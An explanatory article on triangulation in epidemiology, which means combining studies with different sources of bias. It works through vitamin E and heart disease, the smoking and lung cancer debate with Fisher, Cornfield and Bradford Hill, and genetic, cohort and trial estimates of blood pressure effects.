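# Triangulation in epidemiology: combining evidence with different sources of bias

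## Why one kind of study rarely settles a causal question

Epidemiology is the study of who in a population gets a disease and why. Asking why raises causal questions, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer or whether a vitamin protects the heart. Epidemiologists can study these questions in several ways, each with its own sources of error. Triangulation means examining one causal question with several kinds of study whose main sources of error differ. The reasoning is that such studies are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer.

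### What a causal effect is

Suppose the question is whether vitamin E supplements prevent heart attacks. The causal effect is the difference between the number of heart attacks a group of people would have if they all took the supplement and the number the same people would have over the same period if none of them did. Each person either takes the supplement or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes. For this reason, Hammerton and Munafò (2021), in *Causal inference with observational data*, describe causal inference as a missing-data problem. In practice, researchers compare people who took the supplement with people who did not. That comparison gives the causal effect only if the second group shows what would have happened to the first group without the supplement.

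Researchers usually summarise such a comparison with the relative risk, which is the risk in the exposed divided by the risk in the unexposed. A relative risk of 1 means no difference, and 2 means a doubling. The American College of Cardiology's *Women's Health Study* (2010) summarises a trial of the same name, in which researchers randomly assigned healthy female health professionals over 45 to vitamin E or a placebo and followed them for about ten years. Of 19,937 women on vitamin E, 482 (2.42%) had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 517 of 19,939 (2.59%) on placebo. Dividing the first risk by the second gives a relative risk of 0.93, meaning the risk was 7% lower with vitamin E.

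A gap of 35 events among nearly 40,000 women could easily be due to chance, so researchers report a confidence interval with the estimate. If they repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, provided chance were the only source of error. The counts above give an interval of roughly 0.82 to 1.05. It includes 1, so the data are compatible with no effect, as well as with a modest benefit or a very slight harm, but not with a risk lower by a third.

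The proviso about chance matters a great deal. An estimate has three parts, which add up (for relative risks, on a logarithmic scale):

estimate = true effect + bias + random error

Random error comes from chance differences in who falls ill in each group. It shrinks as a study grows, so quadrupling the number of participants roughly halves the width of the confidence interval. Bias is systematic error. It stays the same size however many people take part, and the confidence interval does not account for it.

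### Four kinds of bias

People who drink no alcohol do worse on a range of health measures than people who drink a little. A little alcohol may improve health, but there is more than one way the same pattern could appear without any benefit from alcohol.

Confounding is distortion that arises because exposure and outcome share a cause. Here the shared cause might be money: if better-off people are more likely to be light drinkers, and are healthier for other reasons, light drinkers will look healthy whatever alcohol does. Reverse causation means that the outcome, or its early stages, changes the exposure. Some abstainers gave up drinking because they were already ill, as Hammerton and Munafò point out. Davey Smith and Ebrahim, in *Mendelian Randomization*, give another case. People with low cholesterol have higher rates of several cancers, which sounds like a warning against lowering cholesterol,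 but an early cancer may itself lower cholesterol many years before anyone diagnoses it. (Some epidemiologists file this under confounding, since the early disease is then a cause of both the exposure and the later diagnosis.)

Selection bias comes from who enters a study, stays in it or survives to join it. Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025) give the example of alcohol and dementia in *Evidence triangulation in health research*. If alcohol causes dementia in susceptible people, mostly before the age at which a study recruits people without dementia, the drinkers left to recruit are the resistant ones. Alcohol can then look beneficial even though it is harmful.

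Measurement error is inaccurate recording of the exposure, the outcome or the confounders. A person with dementia may misremember how much they used to drink, and a patient trying to explain an illness may search their memory harder than a healthy person. Such errors depend on the disease and can bias a result in either direction. Purely random error in recording the exposure is more predictable. Charles Spearman showed mathematically in 1904 that it weakens associations, making a real effect look smaller than it is.

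### Vitamin E and heart disease

*Vitamin E consumption and the risk of coronary heart disease in men* (Rimm and colleagues, 1993) reports a cohort study, in which people choose their own exposures and researchers record what happens to them. In 1986, 39,910 American men in the health professions filled in a detailed questionnaire about their diet. Over four years of follow-up, the researchers counted 667 cases of coronary disease. Men who consumed more than 60 international units of vitamin E a day had a relative risk of 0.64 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.83) compared with men who consumed less than 7.5. Men who had taken supplements of at least 100 units a day for two years or more had a relative risk of 0.63 (0.47 to 0.84) compared with men who took none. Both estimates are adjusted for age and several coronary risk factors.

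A cohort study of female nurses, published the same year, suggested a benefit of about the same size. The benefit was also biologically plausible, because oxidation helps low-density lipoprotein, the particle that carries "bad" cholesterol, enter the artery wall, and vitamin E is an antioxidant. Rimm and colleagues wrote that their data did not prove a causal relation and that public advice should wait for more studies. Even so, about one American adult in four was taking vitamin E supplements before randomized evidence became available, according to *Randomized trials of vitamin E in the treatment and prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Eidelman and colleagues, 2004).

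The early trial evidence was mixed. *The role of vitamin E in the prevention of heart disease*, a review written while larger trials were still running, describes the Cambridge Heart Antioxidant Study, in which patients with diseased coronary arteries had 47% fewer heart attacks on vitamin E but no fewer deaths. By 2004 Eidelman and colleagues had combined seven large trials, six of which had shown no significant effect. The combined odds ratios, which are close to relative risks when the outcome is uncommon, were 0.98 (0.94 to 1.03) for any important cardiovascular event, 1.00 (0.92 to 1.09) for nonfatal heart attacks, and 1.00 (0.94 to 1.05) for cardiovascular death.

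The Women's Health Study, published in 2005, had similar results, except that slightly fewer women taking vitamin E died of cardiovascular disease. Slawson's summary for family doctors puts the difference at about one fewer death for every 586 women treated for ten years, with an interval of 306 to 6,058. Deaths from all causes did not fall significantly. Slawson still concluded that vitamin E does not prevent cardiovascular disease in healthy women of this age.

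Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between cohorts and trials, because the intervals don't overlap. Rimm's ends at 0.83, and the trials' interval for nonfatal heart attacks starts at 0.92. A bigger cohort with the same bias would not have helped. One a hundred times as large would have given a narrower interval, about 0.62 to 0.66, around the same wrong estimate.

The cohorts and the trials could both be right if, as some people suggested, the trials had used the wrong dose or had not lasted long enough. Davey Smith and Ebrahim call this special pleading, and for vitamin E they have a good case. The cohorts had examined supplements taken for two to five years, and the trials tested essentially the same supplements for a similar period. According to a University of Bristol news item on work by Debbie Lawlor and colleagues, supplements in the trials also produced blood levels similar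 to those that had looked protective in the earlier studies.

That leaves bias, most likely from confounding. In *Clustered Environments and Randomized Genes*, Davey Smith, Lawlor and colleagues (2007) tested for correlations between all 4,560 pairs of 96 social, behavioural and physiological characteristics in British women aged 60 to 79. They found that 45% of the pairs passed a significance threshold that 1% would pass by chance. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median of 0.08, but an exposure weakly linked to many causes of disease can still be substantially confounded. Statistical adjustment reduces confounding but leaves some behind, called residual confounding, because researchers have no data on some confounders and measure others badly.

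Vitamin levels follow this pattern, though some more than others. Lawlor's group compared women with different vitamin E levels in the same British cohort. Davey Smith's *Triangulation and Mendelian randomization* lists the points of comparison, which include childhood social position, manual social class, having no car, smoking, exercise and leg length (a marker of childhood nutrition). The group found that deprivation in childhood and in adulthood was related to blood levels of both vitamin C and vitamin E. In *Vitamin C is not associated with coronary heart disease risk*, the link between vitamin C and heart disease disappeared once the group took social position across the whole of life into account.

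*Which Circulating Antioxidant Vitamins Are Confounded by Socioeconomic Deprivation?* (Talwar, McConnachie and colleagues, 2010), a Scottish study, found that people in overcrowded homes had blood levels of vitamin C and carotenoids (plant pigments such as beta-carotene) 19 to 39% lower than other people. Vitamin E did not follow this pattern and was, if anything, higher in people with some unhealthy characteristics. For example, it was 9.5% higher in those with a large waist relative to their hips, which cholesterol levels partly explained. The blood data therefore make a firmer case for social confounding of vitamin C than of vitamin E. But blood levels don't measure the decision to buy a supplement and keep taking it for two years, and people who do that may look after themselves in ways no questionnaire records. The trials make it very likely that something other than the vitamin produced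 most of the cohort result, but they cannot identify what it was.

### Why trials are not enough

Epidemiologists cannot run trials for many exposures. Nobody can ethically assign people to smoke for thirty years, and a trial of lifelong drinking would have to begin with adolescents. Gutierrez and colleagues describe a more modest attempt, the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial, which stopped early. Even if completed, it would have had too few participants to detect effects on most cancers, and it would have provided no estimates for people under 50 or for consequences after its planned ten years of follow-up. Trials also have their own biases, for instance when more people drop out of one group than the other.

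### The definition and its five criteria

The fullest attempt to turn the response to this into a method is by Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*. They borrow the word from surveying, where it has meant, since at least the 1600s, working out a distance that is hard to measure from others that are easier. In epidemiology the hard thing to measure is the unbiased causal effect. They define triangulation as "strengthening causal inferences by integrating results from several different approaches", where each approach has its own key sources of potential bias and researchers can assume those sources to be largely unrelated. They chose the word "approach" over "study design" because two comparisons within a single cohort can have quite different biases. Their minimum criteria are these:

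1. Researchers compare results from at least two approaches, and ideally more, whose key sources of bias differ and are unrelated.
2. The approaches address the same underlying causal question.
3. The comparison takes account of how long, and at what time of life, each approach measures exposure.
4. Researchers state the key sources of bias in each approach.
5. Where feasible they also state the expected direction of each bias, and ideally some of the biases run in opposite directions.

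"Unrelated" in the first criterion refers to the process that produces a bias, so two approaches can meet the criterion even if their biases share a name. Confounding can affect a cohort because researchers measured wealth poorly, and it can affect a trial because someone tampered with the random allocation. There is no reason for those two faults to produce the same false relative risk. The last criterion strengthens this argument. If one approach should exaggerate an effect and another should understate it, but both show the effect, bias is a much less likely explanation for the two results.

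The third criterion is useful for vitamin E. A critic could still argue that taking supplements for a few years is not long enough to have an effect. Some genetic variants slightly raise antioxidant levels for life. Medicom, a publisher of medical conference news, reports a study of such variants that found no reduction in coronary disease either. Genetic studies can also mislead, but they are not biased by who chooses to take supplements or who drops out of a trial.

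### What does not count

Repeating a study in new people, known as replication, protects against chance findings but does little against a bias that the new study shares. The men's and women's cohorts of 1993 had similar results, for example, but that agreement did little to rule out a bias common to both. Lawlor and colleagues see some similarity between triangulation and "consistency", one of the considerations that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed for judging causation, but consistency across studies with the same flaw is weak evidence of causation.

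Meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from many studies, has the same limit when the studies are alike. In the equation given earlier, averaging shrinks the random error but not the shared bias. Gutierrez and colleagues explain that the combined result rests on all the assumptions of the contributing studies, plus those of the statistical procedure. They consider meta-analyses more useful when they group studies by their features, since these can show which features drive the results.

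Reanalysing one dataset with several statistical methods is perhaps the easiest of the three to mistake for triangulation, because the methods can look so different. An analyst might adjust for income and smoking by regression, then match people on their estimated probability of taking the supplement, then reweight the sample. All of these methods use the same recorded incomes and smoking histories, with the same errors and gaps. Lawlor and colleagues warn that when they agree, "the similar answer is likely to be the (residually) confounded answer". They still recommend using several methods to check whether a result depends on the choice of statistical model.

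Hammerton and Munafò distinguish statistical from design-based approaches but concede that the distinction is not absolute. They class regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off, with natural experiments, as a design with its own sources of bias, but Lawlor and colleagues list it among the statistical methods that do not amount to triangulation when analysts apply them to the same data. The important question in each case is whether the error most likely to spoil one result would also spoil the other, which is not always clear from the name of the method.

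## Bradford Hill's viewpoints and the smoking debate

Smoking is the best-known case in which epidemiologists settled a causal question without a trial. In 1950 cigarettes were one of the two main suspected causes of the rise in lung cancer, and by 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The debate between those years, much of it with the statistician Ronald Fisher, led to the first calculation of how large a hidden bias would have to be to explain a result away. Smoking was also the running example in the lecture where Austin Bradford Hill set out his nine viewpoints on causation.

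### Case-control studies and the British doctors

The other suspected cause was air pollution. Doll and Hill (1950) pointed out in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* that some forms of pollution had increased over the previous fifty years, as had cigarette smoking, so the timing was only suggestive. They cited a German study from 1939 in which only 3 of 86 men with lung cancer were non-smokers and 56 were heavy smokers. Interpreting such figures requires knowing how much similar men without lung cancer smoked.

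A case-control study makes that comparison. Researchers recruit people who have the disease (the cases) and similar people who don't (the controls), then ask both groups about their past. *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes such a study by Doll and Hill's team, which interviewed 2,475 patients, including 489 with confirmed lung cancer and 220 with probable lung cancer. The team counted anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year as a smoker. The lung cancer patients included fewer non-smokers and more heavy smokers than the controls. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published a similar result from the United States in the same year.

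A case-control study cannot measure the risk of disease directly, because the researchers decide how many cases to recruit. The American statistician Jerome Cornfield showed in the 1950s that it can still estimate the relative risk if the disease is uncommon. But the estimate can still be biased, because patients with lung cancer may remember their smoking differently from other patients, interviewers may press them harder, and people in hospital for other reasons may smoke more or less than the general population.

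A cohort study avoids most of these problems by recording smoking before the outcome is known. Doll and Hill asked British doctors about their smoking and then counted deaths. *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) gives the yearly death rates from lung cancer: 0.07 per 1,000 among non-smokers, 0.57 among doctors smoking 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 at 15 to 24, and 2.27 at 25 or more. The risks relative to non-smokers are about 8, 20 and 32. *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Burney, 1959) reports that smokers who gave up reduced their risk, most of all if they had stopped at least ten years earlier.

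### Fisher's objection

Fisher, who had introduced random assignment into experiments, thought the evidence on smoking and lung cancer justified further research but not a public campaign. In letters to the *British Medical Journal* titled *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (Fisher, 1957), he offered two other explanations for the association. One was reverse causation, meaning that a pre-cancerous condition with chronic inflammation might lead people to smoke. The other was confounding by genotype, in which the same genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. He did not claim to have shown that either was true.

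He also denied that the dose-response pattern and the benefit of quitting were independent evidence. If a genotype explains why smokers get more cancer than non-smokers, it could also explain why heavy smokers get more than light ones. People who quit voluntarily may also differ genetically from people who keep smoking.

Fisher (1958), in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, used German data on male twins to argue that genes affect smoking. Smoking habits were distinctly different in 12 of 51 identical pairs (24%) and in 16 of 31 non-identical pairs (52%). A critic replied that identical twins may copy each other. Fisher (1958), in *Cancer and Smoking*, answered with data on mostly female twins, some of whom had grown up apart. Habits differed in 4 of the 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth and in 5 of the 26 raised together, so imitation did not seem to be the reason for the resemblance.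 This was a good reply, though the numbers are small. But Fisher also needed to show that the genes behind smoking raise the risk of lung cancer, and he had no data on that.

Fisher also pointed to two facts that seemed to conflict with the causal theory. First, patients with lung cancer were less likely than other patients to say they inhaled. This was a real anomaly, although it depended on people's own descriptions of how they smoked. Second, lung cancer was increasing faster in men, while the big recent increase in smoking had been among women. This argument is weaker because, on the causal theory as Fisher himself described it, the cancer appears only "after a long interval". Death rates in the 1950s would then reflect smoking decades earlier, when few women smoked. Lung cancer in women did rise steeply later.

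The rise in lung cancer was a problem for the genetic theory, since a population's genes don't change much within a generation. *Causation, mediation and explanation* treats the time trends as having effectively refuted Fisher. Fisher's answer was that he never expected genotype to explain the rise, and that the difference between smokers and non-smokers need not have the same cause as the trend. He was logically right, but he then needed a second, unnamed cause for the rise, while the smoking theory could explain both.

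### Cornfield's condition

In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues reviewed the evidence and replied to the critics. In their first appendix, which Schield (1999) quotes in *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions*, they considered a hypothetical "hormone X" that causes lung cancer and is more common in smokers. They asked how much more common it would have to be to explain the whole association between smoking and lung cancer.

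Suppose smoking has no effect. Let p₁ be the proportion of smokers with X and p₀ the proportion of non-smokers with it. Let a be the risk of lung cancer for people with X and b the lower risk for people without it, whether or not they smoke. Then:

risk in smokers = p₁a + (1 − p₁)b

risk in non-smokers = p₀a + (1 − p₀)b

The apparent relative risk, r, is the first line divided by the second. Poole, in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, sets out the rearrangement, which in this notation is:

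p₁/p₀ = r + (b / ap₀) × [(1 − p₀)r − (1 − p₁)]

Since X is commoner in smokers, 1 − p₀ is larger than 1 − p₁, and r is greater than 1. The part in square brackets is therefore positive, so p₁/p₀ must be greater than r. If smokers have nine times the risk, X must be more than nine times as common among them. (Exactly nine times is enough only if nobody without X ever gets the disease.)

For example, suppose that X raises the risk fiftyfold, from 10 to 500 cases per 100,000 people, and that 5% of non-smokers have X. The risk in non-smokers is then 0.05 × 500 + 0.95 × 10, or 34.5 per 100,000. If X is nine times as common in smokers, 45% of them have it and their risk is 0.45 × 500 + 0.55 × 10, or 230.5 per 100,000, which gives a relative risk of only 6.7. For the relative risk to reach nine, about 61% of smokers would need to have X, about twelve times the proportion in non-smokers. If 20% of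 non-smokers had X, no hidden cause of this kind could explain a ninefold relative risk, because at least 180% of smokers would need to have it.

Researchers could now check possible confounders. Abraham Lilienfeld, one of Cornfield's co-authors, compared the personalities of smokers and non-smokers. The neurotic trait most strongly linked to smoking was "very often" feeling like smashing things for no good reason, which 18 of 903 smokers and 7 of 903 non-smokers reported. The trait was about 2.6 times as common among smokers, which is too small a difference to explain relative risks of 5 or 10.

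Schield also applies the condition to Fisher's twins, comparing the twofold gap in the German data (51% against 24%) with the ninefold gap that Cornfield required. The comparison doesn't really work, because those percentages show how often twins differ in their smoking, and nobody can tell from them how common a gene is among smokers. The condition still weakened Fisher's argument, because to meet it he had to propose a gene of a particular strength, and he never did.

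In a later commentary that Schield excerpts, the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke points out that a gene that strong could still exist, and that a small relative risk does not prove confounding. A small relative risk just leaves more possible confounders that could explain it. For vitamin E, the men who consumed least had about 1.6 times the coronary risk of the men who consumed most, and plenty of healthy habits could differ by that much between the two groups. The condition also does not protect against selection bias or measurement error.

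### Hill's nine viewpoints

Hill gave his lecture in January 1965 to the Royal Society of Medicine's new section on occupational medicine. He supposed that an association was too clear to attribute to chance, and asked what to consider before concluding that causation is the most likely explanation.

| Viewpoint | What to look for | One of Hill's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | A large relative risk | Chimney sweeps' death rate from scrotal cancer was some 200 times that of workers not specially exposed to tar or mineral oils |
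| Consistency | The same association in different places, circumstances and times, and with different observers | 29 retrospective and 7 prospective inquiries linked smoking with lung cancer |
| Specificity | An association limited to particular people and diseases | Welsh nickel refiners had far too many lung and nasal cancers, but no excess of other deaths |
| Temporality | Exposure before disease | A diet may lead to a disease, or early disease may change the diet |
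| Biological gradient | More disease with more exposure | Lung cancer deaths rise with the number of cigarettes smoked daily |
| Plausibility | A believable biological mechanism | A 19th-century essayist ridiculed the idea, later proved right, that vermin spread typhus |
| Coherence | No serious conflict with known facts about the disease | Smokers have changes in the lining of their airways, and substances in smoke cause skin cancer in animals |
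| Experiment | Less disease after people remove the cause | A workshop reduces its dust, or people stop smoking |
| Analogy | Similar causes with known effects | After thalidomide and rubella, slighter evidence would do against another drug or virus in pregnancy |

Hill's reasoning about strength of association is close to Cornfield's. He argued that any other explanation for the lung cancer figures would have to be so closely tied to smoking, and to the amount smoked, that it should be easy to detect. He was less confident about coronary disease, where smokers had at most double the death rate of nonsmokers and diet or lack of exercise might be responsible.

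### What triangulation takes from the list

Hill's main contribution to triangulation was his discussion of consistency. He borrowed an example in which researchers ask ulcer patients about recent domestic crises and use hernia patients as controls. A man whose wife has just left him still has to go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he may put off a hernia operation. Crises will then look like a cause of ulcers, and repeating the study exactly would never expose the mistake. So Hill gave little extra weight to the same result from the same kind of inquiry, but a good deal to "similar results reached in quite different ways, e.g. prospectively and retrospectively".

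The evidence on smoking had passed this test. Faulty memory or poorly chosen controls could bias a case-control study, but not a cohort study in which doctors reported their smoking before they fell ill. Hill inferred that the association was not due to "some constant error or fallacy that permeates every inquiry". That inference is reasonable for errors of memory and choice of controls, but it does not extend to confounding. In all 36 inquiries the researchers compared people who had chosen to smoke with people who had not, so the gene Fisher proposed would have distorted every result in the same direction. Addressing this shared bias took something other than more case-control and cohort studies.

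Cornfield's calculation was part of the answer, and so was the evidence Hill classed as coherence. Human genotype cannot explain why laboratory animals develop tumours where experimenters apply substances from smoke. Animal studies have a different weakness, because animals may not respond as people do. Hill noted that arsenic causes skin cancer in people, though nobody had managed to show this in any other animal.

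Hill's experiment viewpoint leads toward the natural experiments and trials that triangulation uses. His nickel refinery example illustrates this better than his smoking example, because people who stop smoking choose to do so. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of the refinery's roughly one thousand workers and pensioners died of lung cancer and 11 died of nasal cancer. At national rates, the expected numbers were one and a fraction of one. The refinery had changed its processes in 1923, before anyone suspected a hazard, and men who started work after that year had no nasal cancers and no excess of lung cancer. These men had had less time to develop cancer, but workers' genes and habits did not determine when the processes changed.

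The physician and statistician Joseph Berkson objected that the cohort findings lacked specificity. They linked smoking with so many diseases that he thought something must be wrong with the cohorts. In figures Poole reproduces from a large American cohort, smokers had 10.7 times the lung cancer death rate of non-smokers but only 1.7 times the coronary death rate. But smokers had more extra deaths from coronary disease (363 per 100,000 a year) than from lung cancer (94). Hill replied that the ratios were specific even if the associations were not. Poole accepts Berkson's logic that either the cohorts had a serious flaw or smoking caused many diseases, and the second explanation is correct.

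Berkson's suspicion is still useful in a narrower form. If non-smokers were generally more careful people, they should also have had fewer deaths from accidents, violence and suicide. In the same cohort they had slightly more (101 per 100,000 against 95). Epidemiologists call such deaths a negative control, an outcome that the suspected bias should affect but the exposure should not. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* recommends negative controls in place of specificity.

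Triangulation draws less on Hill's other viewpoints. A single study can show a strong association or a dose-response curve, and the same authors agree with Fisher that confounding can easily produce a dose-response pattern. Plausibility and analogy depend on what biologists already believe, and trials did not confirm the claimed benefit of vitamin E despite its plausible mechanism. Temporality is a requirement for any cause, and reverse causation is one of the biases that can differ between approaches.

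Hill did not use the word triangulation. *Triangulation in biomedical research* (Wolters, 2025) traces the idea to the social sciences of the 1950s, citing the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske (1959) and the sociologist Norman Denzin. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring each of several psychological traits by several methods, to reveal results produced by the method itself. Denzin also included the use of different investigators and rival theories. Epidemiologists had their own literature on causal reasoning, and Mervyn Susser wrote its first book-length treatment, *Causal Thinking in the Health Sciences* (1973).

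### The dispute over scoring

Many researchers use Hill's list as a scorecard. *Does Cannabis Use Contribute to Schizophrenia?* counts five of nine criteria in favour and concludes that the criteria support a causal role. In *The physical activity paradox and all-cause mortality*, two assessors independently rated each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. *Vitamin D and Health* (2026) states that the case for causality gets stronger as more criteria are satisfied, and that satisfying them is in several respects better evidence than a significant result in a randomized trial.

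Hill had rejected "hard-and-fast rules of evidence" in the lecture itself. He said that none of his viewpoints could give indisputable evidence for or against causation, and that none was indispensable. They were meant to help answer the question "is there any other way of explaining the set of facts before us". In *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, Phillips and Goodman (2004) complain that people who teach the viewpoints as a checklist give no method for deciding whether each item is satisfied or how to combine the results.

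Counting how many of Hill's viewpoints an association meets can miss confounding, as the example of vitamin E shows. By the mid-1990s, someone scoring the evidence could have counted consistency, temporality, plausibility, coherence and experiment as met, as many viewpoints as for cannabis. Several of these would have been met whether or not healthier people were choosing the supplements, so the count could not have revealed this confounding.

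A total also doesn't account for the decision that depends on it. Hill would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, since being wrong would do little harm, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes. Lesko and Fox (2025) stress this part of the lecture in *An evolved interpretation of Austin Bradford Hill's causal viewpoints*.

Other epidemiologists have tried to restate the viewpoints in modern causal terms. In *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, Höfler (2005) asks what each viewpoint implies about the outcomes people would have had under different exposures, and warns that some involve so many of these hypothetical comparisons that they may be of little help. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* suggests replacing consistency with more exact questions, such as whether an effect of the same size should carry over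 to another population, and finds limited use for coherence and analogy. This seems harsh on coherence, because laboratory evidence in the smoking debate avoided a bias that all the human studies shared.

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, go further and treat causal inference as measuring an effect, without criteria. Rothman returned to the subject with David Savitz and Neil Pearce in *Hill's Considerations Are Not Causal Criteria* (November 2025). They credit Hill with separating associations from causal effects but argue that no list or algorithm can produce a causal conclusion. They consider strength and dose-response only indirect hints about bias, and say epidemiologists can now examine the biases themselves. One way is quantitative bias analysis, which calculates how far a specified bias could have moved a result. Vandenbroucke traces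 such calculations to Cornfield's appendix. Savitz, Pearce and Rothman also recommend triangulation, mainly to look for informative inconsistencies. They would give consistency more weight the more the studies' methods varied, which is very close to Hill's point about prospective and retrospective inquiries.

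## Making sure the studies answer the same question

Two unbiased studies can disagree because they answer different questions. If one estimates the effect of lower blood pressure over five years and the other over fifty, their results need not match, and a researcher who expects them to may look for a bias that isn't there. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and use a difference between the questions to explain away a result that is wrong. Triangulation therefore begins with writing down the causal question and checking each study against it.

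### Writing down the question

"Does high blood pressure cause heart disease?" is too vague for this purpose. A usable question states the exposure, its amount and duration, the age at which it occurs, the population and the outcome. For example: among 50-year-olds without heart disease, how much would lowering systolic blood pressure by 10 mmHg for five years change the risk of a heart attack during those years? (Systolic pressure is the pressure in the arteries as the heart contracts, in millimetres of mercury, or mmHg.)

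Some exposures are harder to define. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argues that "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" is not a good scientific question, although researchers often assume it is. People lose weight through diet, surgery or cancer, and we would not expect these to have the same effect on mortality. Hernán treats causal inference from observational data as an attempt to imitate a hypothetical randomized trial, the "target trial", so researchers have to say exactly what they are comparing.

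Pearce (2023), in *Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies*, agrees that a well-conducted trial is preferable where one is possible, but denies that imitating one is the starting point for causal inference in general. Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2015), in *Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference*, give the health effects of climate change as an example of a question for which it is hard to imagine a trial at all. Even then, researchers can state the amount and duration of exposure and the outcome they have in mind.

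### Blood pressure and coronary disease

In 2014 Ference and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the effect of systolic blood pressure on coronary heart disease. One was Mendelian randomization, which uses inherited genetic variants that slightly raise or lower blood pressure. The other two were meta-analyses, one of cohort studies and one of drug trials. Lawlor and colleagues later re-examined the comparison as a worked example of triangulation.

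The table shows what each approach measured. Its last row gives rounded estimates from other summaries of the same kinds of evidence. The genetic estimate is from Wang, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), *Association between systolic blood pressure and low-density lipoprotein cholesterol*, and the other two are from *Preventing the Progression of Prehypertension to Hypertension*.

| | Genetic | Cohorts | Trials |
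|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Fatal or non-fatal coronary disease | Fatal coronary disease | Fatal or non-fatal coronary disease |
| Average time at lower pressure | 54.9 years | 13.2 years | 4.6 years |
| Expected bias | Little | Exaggerates the effect | Exaggerates the effect |
| Reduction in coronary risk per 10 mmHg | About 50% | 25% (23 to 27%) | 22% (17 to 27%) |

Lawlor and colleagues expected residual confounding by body fat and height to exaggerate the effect in the cohorts. They expected the trials to exaggerate it too, because the drugs lower diastolic pressure (the pressure between heartbeats) as well as systolic, and Ference's team had credited the whole benefit to the systolic reduction. Extra checks on the genetic estimate suggested little or no bias. If bias explained the differences, the genetic estimate should have been the smallest of the three, but it was the largest,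 at about twice the size of the others.

Ference's team proposed that duration explained the difference. People with the genetic variants have had lower blood pressure all their lives, while people in the trials had had it for less than five years. The three estimates looked broadly consistent when the team plotted them against exposure time. Lawlor and colleagues accepted this explanation and concluded that lower blood pressure prevents coronary disease and that the benefit grows with time.

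The second conclusion is much less secure. The team came up with the explanation after seeing the three estimates, and three estimates in random order would fall in order of duration one time in six. The cohort and trial estimates in the table also overlap, so the pattern depends almost entirely on the genetic one. A straight line from the trial figure to the genetic figure rises by a little over half a percentage point a year and gives a reduction of about 19% at zero years. That would mean nearly all the benefit seen in trials arrives immediately and the rest accumulates very slowly.

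The exposure times are also uncertain. Ference's team counted exposure in the cohorts from the first blood pressure measurement, but someone with high blood pressure at 55 has often had it for years.

### Testing the duration explanation

If the benefit grows with time, it might grow within the trials. Yang, Bidel and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the long-term effects of antihypertensive therapy*, looked for this using individual records from 51 trials with 358,642 participants. They calculated hazard ratios, which compare rates of disease over time and can be read much like relative risks. For each 5 mmHg reduction in systolic pressure, the hazard ratio for major cardiovascular events was 0.88 in each of the first two years, 0.94 in the third, 0.87 in the fourth, 0.97 in the fifth and 0.94 after that. The proportional benefit appeared early and, if anything, weakened. For coronary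 disease alone, it stayed about the same.

Part of the weakening may be due to people stopping their tablets. Among participants who took at least 80% of their medication, the hazard ratio was 0.87 in the first year and 0.84 after five years. Comparisons of later years also have a selection problem, because they include only people who have had no event, and the treated and untreated people who remain may no longer be alike.

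These results count against rapid growth, but not against growth as slow as the line through Ference's three points implies. Growth that slow would add perhaps one to three percentage points over five years for a 5 mmHg reduction, while some of the yearly estimates are uncertain by as much as seven points either way. The median follow-up was only 4.2 years and the participants' average age was over 60, so the trials provide little evidence about the effects of having low blood pressure from youth.

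The absolute benefit does grow with duration. Yang and colleagues found that a 5 mmHg reduction in blood pressure prevented 0.30 events per 100 people in the first year and 1.25 per 100 over five years, although the relative reduction in risk did not grow. Whether the effect increases with time therefore depends on whether the question is about relative or absolute risk.

If longer exposure produced a larger proportional effect, genetic variants that raise blood pressure should have a larger effect on disease that begins later in life. Wang and colleagues tested this in UK Biobank, a large British cohort. For each 10 mmHg of genetically higher pressure, the odds of new coronary disease were 1.30 times as high after age 55, 1.29 times after 60 and 1.37 times after 65, with no evidence that these effects differed. When they also included people who already had coronary disease at enrolment,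 the effect became smaller with age.

These estimates are also much smaller than the usual genetic figure. An odds ratio of 1.30 for higher pressure means the odds are about 23% lower at lower pressure, which is close to what the trials found. At least in this analysis, duration has hardly any gap to explain.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless think their study supports cumulative exposure, because blood pressure before 55 predicted coronary disease even after they accounted for later blood pressure. They warn that their genetic instruments were weak for this purpose. The genetic predictors at different ages were also highly correlated, which makes early and late exposure hard to separate.

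Better support comes from the Framingham Offspring Study, an American cohort. *Long-term moderately elevated LDL-cholesterol and blood pressure* gives an estimated 16-year coronary risk of 6.7% for people whose systolic pressure stayed below 120, 8.4% for those who stayed at 120 to 140, and 8.6% for those who spent eight years below 120 and then eight years at 140 to 160. The estimate changed little when the period of higher pressure came first, as one would expect if total exposure matters. However, the study was observational, so its estimates are open to the same confounding as those from other cohorts.

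All three approaches support the claim that lowering blood pressure prevents coronary disease. It is still unclear whether a lifetime of lower pressure has twice the proportional effect of five years.

### Cholesterol and the 40% rule

LDL cholesterol (the "bad" kind) has a similar gap. Wang and colleagues put the reduction in coronary disease for each 1 mmol/L of lower LDL at about 50% in genetic studies and about 20% in trials. The trials therefore show roughly 40% of the genetic effect, and someone planning a trial might multiply a genetic estimate by 0.4 to predict the result. (On the logarithmic scale that epidemiologists usually use for relative risks, the fraction is nearer a third.)

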